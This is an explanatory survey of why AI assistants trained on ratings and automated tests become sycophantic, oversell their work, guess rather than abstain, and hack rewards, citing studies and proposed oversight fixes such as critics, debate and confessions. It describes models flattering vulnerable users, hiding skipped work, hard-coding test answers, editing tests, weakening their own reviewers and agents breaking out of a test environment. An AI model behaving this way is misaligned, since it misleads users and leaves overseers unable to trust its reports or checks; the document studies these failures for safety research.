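Adding harmlessness data did not help much either. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public datasets in which raters had compared replies for safety. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations largely remained, though scores on the safety tests improved. This is probably because a model can do well on both the safety data and the rest of the training data by behaving well on general requests and badly with a particular kind of user.

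The researchers also let one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had never done in training. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer reading the reasoning would have seen what looked like concern. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's aims.

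No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers concede that the setting in which the assistant gives advice on an action is unrealistic. The results show how training on such ratings affects an assistant, but they can't show how many people give them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI found that real users would reward a sycophantic model. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

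OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage the thumbs data did alone.

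Before release, the new model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the model. The A/B test could hardly have settled whether the testers were right, since it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used to reward the model in training.

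By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities.

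In the later account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a launch even if the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. That rule might have stopped the April update.

### What sycophantic assistants do to people

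OpenAI's accounts describe the model's behaviour but do not measure its effect on users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people. The paper first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which forum members had agreed that the user was in the wrong.

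In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced afterwards that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

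In another experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. The second group trusted the source less, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. A label telling users that they are talking to an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

The comparison model disapproved of the user, so these results mix the effect of flattery with the effect of hearing no criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a neutral conversation did. They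 measured different outcomes than Cheng and colleagues did, but their result suggests that some of the earlier effect came from hearing no criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. At the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their intellectual humility did not change. These effects are small, and nobody yet knows whether they grow over months or level off.

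When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that the plan to let users pick a personality would work badly, because many would pick the sycophantic one.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with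 100 million daily conversations. The most common cause was the assistant validating what the user already believed, such as an elaborate theory that relatives or governments were persecuting them.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A few users later came back regretting messages the assistant had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Many others may have had regrets and never returned to say so, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so a developer who waits for complaints would miss them.

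### Alice and the vegetables

Even a user who forecasts the outcome correctly can mislead the learning algorithm, because a rating doesn't show why the user liked something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose assistant learns her tastes from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

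Standard methods of reward learning tend to miss this difference. When people compare two pieces of behaviour, *h* and *h′*, they consider both how good each one is, R, and the future they expect to follow from it, V. A simple model of their choices is

P(choose *h*) = σ(R(*h*) + V(*h*) − R(*h′*) − V(*h′*)),

where σ is a curve that turns differences into probabilities, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The usual learning method leaves out V and attributes the whole choice to R. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between single steps, the method then learns V instead of R. It gives a high reward to any situation from which people expect good things to follow, even if the situation is unpleasant in itself.

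An imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder illustrates the danger. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for increasingly long periods. Raters will prefer transcripts in which the patient resists for a minute, because that is a step towards a cure. The system then learns to reward the step itself, so an AI therapist can keep collecting reward by never moving on to longer periods, whereas a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

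The paper's mathematical example shows that a modest error in the learned reward can be enough to make training favour harmful behaviour. To apply it to the therapist, suppose that a day of exercises is unpleasant and has a true value of −1, that the next day's session can bring a cure worth 1,000, and that the therapist then waits 100 days on average for another patient. Curing each patient is worth (1,000 − 1)/102, or about 9.8 a day. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 50 for a day of exercises. Under this reward, curing patients earns about 10.3 a day, while repeating the exercises for ever earns 50. Training therefore favours endless exercises, whose true value is −1 a day, the lowest possible in this example.

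So far the evidence for this failure in trained systems comes mainly from video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder it needed to use and stayed there. Reassurance from an assistant could work similarly. People value feeling understood partly because of what usually follows. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt more and more understood by the sycophantic AI, but did not become humbler or feel better understood by other people.

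### Rating the outcome

The most direct fix is to let people rate a reply after they know its consequences. Waiting months for every rating would be impractical, and letting people come to harm to collect training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see the specifications. When the reward came from immediate ratings, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they did not. In RLHS, the simulated customer first decides what to buy. A language model then works out whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, and the grader sees this result before rating the assistant. The simulation can contain mistakes, but as long as it doesn't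 draw on the assistant's claims, the assistant can't raise its reward by distorting the simulation.

A larger language model replaced the human graders during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. They scored each customer's choice from −1 to 1: −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's need, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest product that met the need. The regret rate is how often buyers chose to return the product.

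| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On immediate ratings alone, a developer would have had no reason to choose the better assistant.

The false claim about 8K is no longer rewarded, but a breaker can change the example. Buyers in the study learned whether the product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. An assistant could recommend a $1,500 television without mentioning a suitable one for $1,000. The buyer would be satisfied before and after the purchase, and wouldn't know they could have saved $500. The builder can reply by showing graders all the alternatives, and Liang and colleagues tried a version with complete information.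 That works for a shop with a product list, but not when the developer is as unaware of the harm as the user is.

A long chain of events is also harder to simulate than a purchase. The café's failure depends on eight months of rent, customers and competitors, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may need a more elaborate simulation. Waiting for real outcomes, or measuring long-term satisfaction as OpenAI planned, does not help if the assistant has changed the user's judgement. Someone who follows flattering advice and refuses to apologise may lose a friend, blame the friend, and still think a year later that the advice was good.

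### Other graders and smaller weights

Flattery has less effect on a bystander. The Reddit users who condemned behaviour that the models endorsed had nothing to gain from excusing it. A paid rater or another AI could therefore grade the conversation in the user's place. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can't tailor its reply to that person's weaknesses, although it can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

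One study tested an outside grader, GPT-4o-mini, by having it remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. The filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy conversations and political questions, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

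Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the reply that posed more risk to the user's independence. Even expert outside graders can misjudge the quality of work, and they don't know what the user cares about. The woman with the café might understand the risk and want to take it anyway. A grader that punishes every supportive reply would replace her values with its own, which Sharma and colleagues count as another way to disempower her.

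A developer could keep users' ratings but give them less weight. Suppose the total reward is

main reward + *w* × user's rating,

and the main reward deducts 2 points for flattery. Flattery raises an ordinary user's rating by 1 point and a dependent user's rating by 5. With *w* = 1, flattering the ordinary user loses a point overall, but flattering the dependent user gains 3. Only a weight below 0.4 removes the incentive in both cases. A developer who looks at average ratings would not discover this, because the dependent users are too few to affect the average.

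Setting the weight to zero would remove the button's incentive, but it would also discard useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Developers could keep this information by having people investigate disliked conversations without turning the ratings into a reward. The assistant would then be rewarded for flattery only if the main grader also gave it high scores.

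### Tests that can stop a release

The most obvious failure in April 2025 was that OpenAI had doubts from its testers but no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against users' approval. Requiring a model to pass a sycophancy test before launch addresses this. Such a test can catch a model that has become more flattering towards everyone, but it would miss the therapy model, which targeted only 2% of its users.

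Testers could catch that model by submitting the same request from users with different backgrounds and comparing the replies, but only if they included the right backgrounds, which outsiders can only guess. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which the developer can do but an outside tester usually can't. Even then, their AI judges recognised open encouragement of harm but could miss subtler steering, such as talking a user out of a booking.

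The definition of sycophancy also matters. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies for their experiments but found that people often took them as approval. The study's main measure counts only explicit endorsement or disapproval of what the user did, so it would miss an assistant that helped the woman write her resignation letter without ever calling the café a good idea.

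## What if the grader cannot tell good work from work that looks good?

A charity asks an assistant whether after-school tutoring improves exam results. The assistant has to read forty studies and re-analyse the data from the eight that published it. Three of these datasets are tidy, but the other five have missing labels and awkward formats, and the assistant gives up on them.

The assistant could admit that it analysed only three of the eight datasets and warn that the conclusion may change. Or it could write that it "re-analysed the available data" and found the benefit of tutoring robust, so that readers assume it covered all eight. The grader, who has twenty minutes and doesn't open the files, gives the candid report 5 out of 10 and the confident one 8. The charity then spends its budget on tutoring that, according to the other five datasets, doesn't work.

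Research is hard to check, so even a grader who wants the truth, has no stake in the answer, and hasn't been flattered can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good.

Suppose an assistant keeps working on the difficult datasets. It finishes them 40% of the time and gets a 9, and otherwise admits failure and gets a 5, so its average reward is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6. If it instead skips the hard parts and writes a misleading report, it gets an 8 when the grader misses this and a 0 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches one misleading report in ten, skipping earns an average of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so training favours skipping. The grader would have to catch more than 17.5% of misleading reports for persisting to earn more. The clerk in the invoice example could do that with a spot check, because each case only required comparing two prices, but checking an awkward dataset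 may take as long as analysing it.

### Training on hurried judgements

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. It used two small open models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs to solve set problems.

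For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies. They had too few ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how evaluators test programs. In a trial, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for its problem.

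People then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators accepted |
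|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed in any of the three cases. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so an evaluator guessing at random would have been wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

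The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. Before training, a model might argue for one answer and then switch to the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

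When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the reward was the problem. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

The programming reward was deliberately narrow, although its correlation with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63). The experiment also didn't test whether more time or expertise would have protected the evaluators.

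### Overselling in long tasks

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported a similar pattern in far more capable assistants. His Redwood Research report, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

On large, loosely specified tasks, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They tended to skip tricky parts whose absence was hard to notice, then handed in long lists of what they had done. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done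 the conversion, it said it hadn't.

Another assistant ran a script to set up new machines. The script failed with visible error messages, but the assistant reported that the task was done. Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but he would consider a colleague pathologically dishonest for behaving like this.

He often had a second AI review the work, which helped, but the reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. Assistants that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made them less critical. When an assistant cheated and exaggerated, it accomplished less but its work looked better, so a reviewer's verdict could be a poor measure of real progress.

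Greenblatt calls this behaviour *apparent-success-seeking*. He suspects that it comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, and doubts that the models are deliberately sabotaging the work. His main explanation is that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for silently leaving out parts where they might visibly fail, which is the same incentive as in the tutoring example. He inferred this from the models' behaviour and hadn't examined their training.

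His evidence has other limits. He gives AIs unusually difficult tasks and lets them run unattended for a long time, which he thinks makes the problem more common. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. People told him that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. But a reader replied with examples from AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, including agents that used a chess program in a tournament where they were supposed to play the games themselves.

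Greenblatt had expected much better behaviour from the two models, based on Anthropic's own reports. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual tasks and part to Anthropic tuning its models to do well on its own measures. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned by a significant margin. Greenblatt guessed, from published evidence alone, that it was somewhat better but not hugely.

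He gave a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI for work like his, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts allow for tasks getting harder as the models improve. He thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is.

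### Why guessing pays

The candid report on tutoring lost marks for stating what its writer didn't know. Many AI tests similarly discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0.

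*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements. Although benchmarks don't train models directly, developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, algorithms and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

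A penalty for errors can remove the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make abstaining better whenever confidence is below a threshold *t*, the developer should therefore set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The table gives the average score for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
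|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it usually declined to answer. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate.

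Later training can reinforce false answers because pretraining already produces them, even from text without errors. A fact that appears only once, such as a birthday in a local obituary, follows no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

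Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered all four models' scores (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who wanted to top a leaderboard would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four scores (GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30). But the check misses any mistake the model makes both times. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a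 2026 paper, makes this point about agreement checks in general.

A model can say "I don't know" more often without weighing the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models at several stages of their training. With a confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when the prompt told them how likely their answer was to be right. A developer who looked only at the abstention rate might think these models had learned caution, when they had mostly responded to the wording.

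Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds, but it did so inconsistently at thresholds it hadn't seen in training. Another approach is to have the model estimate its confidence and let an ordinary program decide whether to release the answer. The program always applies the threshold correctly, but the estimates may be wrong. After Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of questions, they worked poorly on another. At a threshold of 75%, the program did worse than simply offering "I abstain".

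All these experiments used questions with known answers. On a hard-to-check task, a penalty applies only when the grader notices the error. If the grader notices one error in ten and gives full marks to the other nine, the penalty needed for a 75% confidence threshold rises from 3 to 39. If the penalty is below 9, even making a claim the assistant knows is false increases its expected reward. Penalties as large as 39 would also teach the assistant to leave out true claims that a grader might mistake for errors.

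### Scoring the assistant's confidence

Instead of making the assistant choose between an answer and silence, training can ask how confident it is and score that number. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard rule, the Brier score, can be written as

score = 1 − (*q* − *y*)².

If an assistant states confidence *q* in an answer that is right with probability *p*, its average score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)², which is highest when *q* equals *p*. An assistant that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 if it states 60% confidence and 0.64 if it states 95%.

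This is closely related to the penalty for errors. An assistant that states 60% confidence in effect answers at every threshold below 60% and abstains at every threshold above it. Moon notes that scoring rules of this kind are mixtures of the scores for single thresholds, apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right.

Used alone, the rule lets an assistant earn full marks by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a right answer closes this loophole. An honest assistant then earns 1 + *p*² on average, so a better answer always earns more.

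For a research report, however, *y* is only the grader's verdict. If graders approve 80% of polished reports whose main claim is false, the assistant maximises its score by stating 80% confidence in that claim, even if it knows the claim is false. Like the human simulator in the SmartVault game, it has learned to predict the grader's verdict.

### Giving the grader help

One way to improve the verdict is to train a better reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to ignore features of a reply that don't help predict which reply people prefer. That should stop an assistant from earning reward by padding its answers if the raters don't prefer longer ones. But some evaluators in the reading experiment found invented statistics convincing. If raters are also convinced by them, invented statistics will help predict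 which replies they prefer, and the reward model will learn to reward replies that contain them.

*Scalable oversight* uses AI to help people assess work they couldn't assess alone. The simplest version is an AI critic. Another model reads the tutoring report, along with the files, and lists possible faults, such as "there are results for only three of the eight datasets". The grader checks the list before scoring the report. Developers can train the critic by rewarding it for finding faults that the grader confirms.

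Greenblatt's experience gives a rough idea of how much review can achieve. He tailored a combination of prompts and AI review to the problems he was seeing, and this fixed about 80% of one and about 50% of another. In the tutoring example, even a critic that caught half of the misleading reports would give honest work the higher average reward. But training changes which reports the critic sees. Suppose it catches 60% of those that never mention the five datasets, but only 10% of those that list them under "future work". The second kind still earns 7.2 on average, so training makes it more common. Greenblatt noticed a milder form of this problem. When his automated system used reviews to decide what to do next, other reviewers seemed to become somewhat worse at judging the project.

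*Debate* gives a second model a reason to look for the faults that the first would rather hide:

1. One model argues that the grader should accept the report, and another argues against it.
2. When they disagree about a broad claim, they narrow it down. "The benefit is robust" might become "the assistant re-analysed all eight datasets", and then "there is a results file for the fifth dataset".
3. The grader checks only this last claim and names a winner.
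4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

In a debate, one model has to defend every claim in a report, and its opponent has to find only one that fails. The grader then checks that one claim, even if the report contains a thousand. Debate works only if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it.

Having two AIs debate an answer in front of the grader might not expose its flaws. A dishonest debater could build an argument from hundreds of plausible steps, one of them wrong. The opponent might be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step, so the grader would see an argument that nobody had refuted. If both debaters come from the same model, they may also share a blind spot, in which case neither would raise the problem.

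*Recursive reward modelling* trains AI assistants in stages, with each stage helping people grade the work of the next. People first train helpers on small jobs they can judge, such as checking whether a program ran on a particular file or whether a quoted figure matches its source. With these helpers, people can grade a whole research report, and they use those grades to train an assistant that writes and evaluates reports. That assistant then helps them grade something larger, such as a year's research programme.

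Each stage inherits the mistakes of the one before. If the helpers learned to produce checks that merely look thorough, the report's grader will trust those checks too much. Checking each piece separately also misses some faults. An assistant might choose the three datasets that favour tutoring and then analyse them flawlessly. Each helper would approve its part, and only someone who asked how the assistant chose the datasets would find the problem.

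Another method makes the work easier to check, which could counteract the kind of tangled code that misled the student programmers. Developers train a small, weak model as a checker, using problems with known answers. They reward a helpful version of the assistant for correct solutions that the checker accepts, and another version for wrong solutions that it accepts. They then train the checker on both kinds of solution and repeat the process. They hope the helpful version learns to set out its reasoning so clearly that people can follow it too.

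This works best where developers already have an answer key. A new question about tutoring doesn't have one, so the developer has to hope that the checker's skill carries over from problems that have one. The assistant may also avoid the best statistical method because the checker can't follow it, and use a cruder one that gives the wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of critics, debate and similar aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds ordinary mistakes may still miss the ones that remain after a model is trained against it.

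### Paying separately for an admission

When Greenblatt asked his assistants whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically replied at once that they hadn't. A developer could make that question part of training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

After the model finishes its answer, it receives a prompt to write a confession. In the confession, it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model does not lose reward by admitting that it took a shortcut.

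In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not followed the instruction.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

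OpenAI also tried a weak model as the grader for both the answer and the confession. As training went on, the weak grader scored the answers higher, while a stronger grader rated them less accurate. But the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false one. The experiment was small, and OpenAI doesn't present it as proof that confessions would stay honest under much more training.

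If the assistant confessed, the charity would learn that it had skipped five datasets. But the report itself would still earn an 8, so training would keep favouring such reports. If the developer used the confession to lower that score, the assistant would lose at least 3 points for admitting the omission and would again have a reason to hide it.

A confession can also be honest and wrong. Most of the failures OpenAI found came from real confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Suppose the assistant hands the five difficult datasets to a second AI, which replies that it has analysed them all and found nothing unusual. The assistant believes this and puts it in the report. When asked to confess, it truthfully says it knows of no omissions.

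## How do assistants pass a test without doing the task?

A coding assistant in training often gets its reward from a program that runs a few tests on its work, so code that handles only the tested cases can earn the full reward.

Suppose the task is to write a payroll program for a care home. Staff earn £12 an hour, or £18 between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. One of the three tests is a shift from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., which should pay £132. The assistant's program handles daytime shifts correctly but pays the ordinary rate for any shift that runs past midnight. After trying several times to find the mistake and failing, the assistant adds a line that returns £132 whenever a shift starts at 8 p.m. and ends at 4 a.m. All three tests pass, and the assistant gets full reward. When the care home uses the program, a nurse who works from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. gets £96 instead of £138.

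The assistant could also have edited the test (which would be altering the grader's information) or copied a finished program it found. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a test task with information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. The care home might be happy with a copied program, but a developer who rewards copying is training the assistant to look for answers, when the aim was to teach it to write programs.

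People who use coding assistants describe similar behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The complaints are unverified, and they can't show how often assistants cheat, because few people post about a task that went well.

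### Tests that no honest program can pass

To measure cheating, researchers usually have to read a model's work or trust another AI to judge it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a simpler method, changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. In the payroll example, the expected £132 would become £133 while the hourly rates stayed the same. A program that follows the description would then fail the tests, so a model can pass only by cheating.

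The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of a set of tasks drawn from repairs to large software projects, but on only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of change.

Some models edited the tests. Others recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, as in the payroll example. A few redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the expected answer succeeded. In the software repair tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

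### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer-security skills broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The "Lessons for Alignment" section of OpenAI's technical report, published the following month, traces some of the behaviour to training.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library, a package of code that other programs use, without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden original and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. Instead, it gained access to the original and copied it. The copy matched perfectly, so the agent received a reward, and training reinforced what it had done.

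OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that this kind of cheating had increased in the runs that led up to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's saved history. OpenAI points out that the line is hard to draw, because finding a shortcut is often what an agent should do.

The security test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when OpenAI let them work for longer.

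These figures don't prove that impossibility caused the cheating. The test's creators suspected that some of the 198 tasks were impossible, but others may only be very hard. Hard tasks also keep an agent working longer, which gives it more time to try cheating. The failure story is much the same whether a task is impossible or merely beyond the agent, because in both cases the agent can get the reward only by cheating.

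### Why careful designers set impossible tasks

OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents some impossible training tasks. One task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, but the agent had no internet access. Another required a social media post to show a particular time, but the website had no way for the agent to set one. The agent got the reward for the second task by going beyond the tools it was supposed to use. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks, but unreliable equipment, small configuration errors and the number of tasks make it hard to catch them all.

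Expert review does not solve the problem either. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians had checked. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, later found errors in about a third of the official solutions. A model that reasoned correctly about one of those problems would be marked wrong. The post also cites an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. In 18.8% of the tasks audited, the tests checked for something the task description hadn't mentioned. The payroll tests would have this fault if they required wages rounded to the nearest 5p and nobody had told the assistant.

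FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are meant to measure models, not train them. But developers build training tasks in much the same way, often with less care per task.

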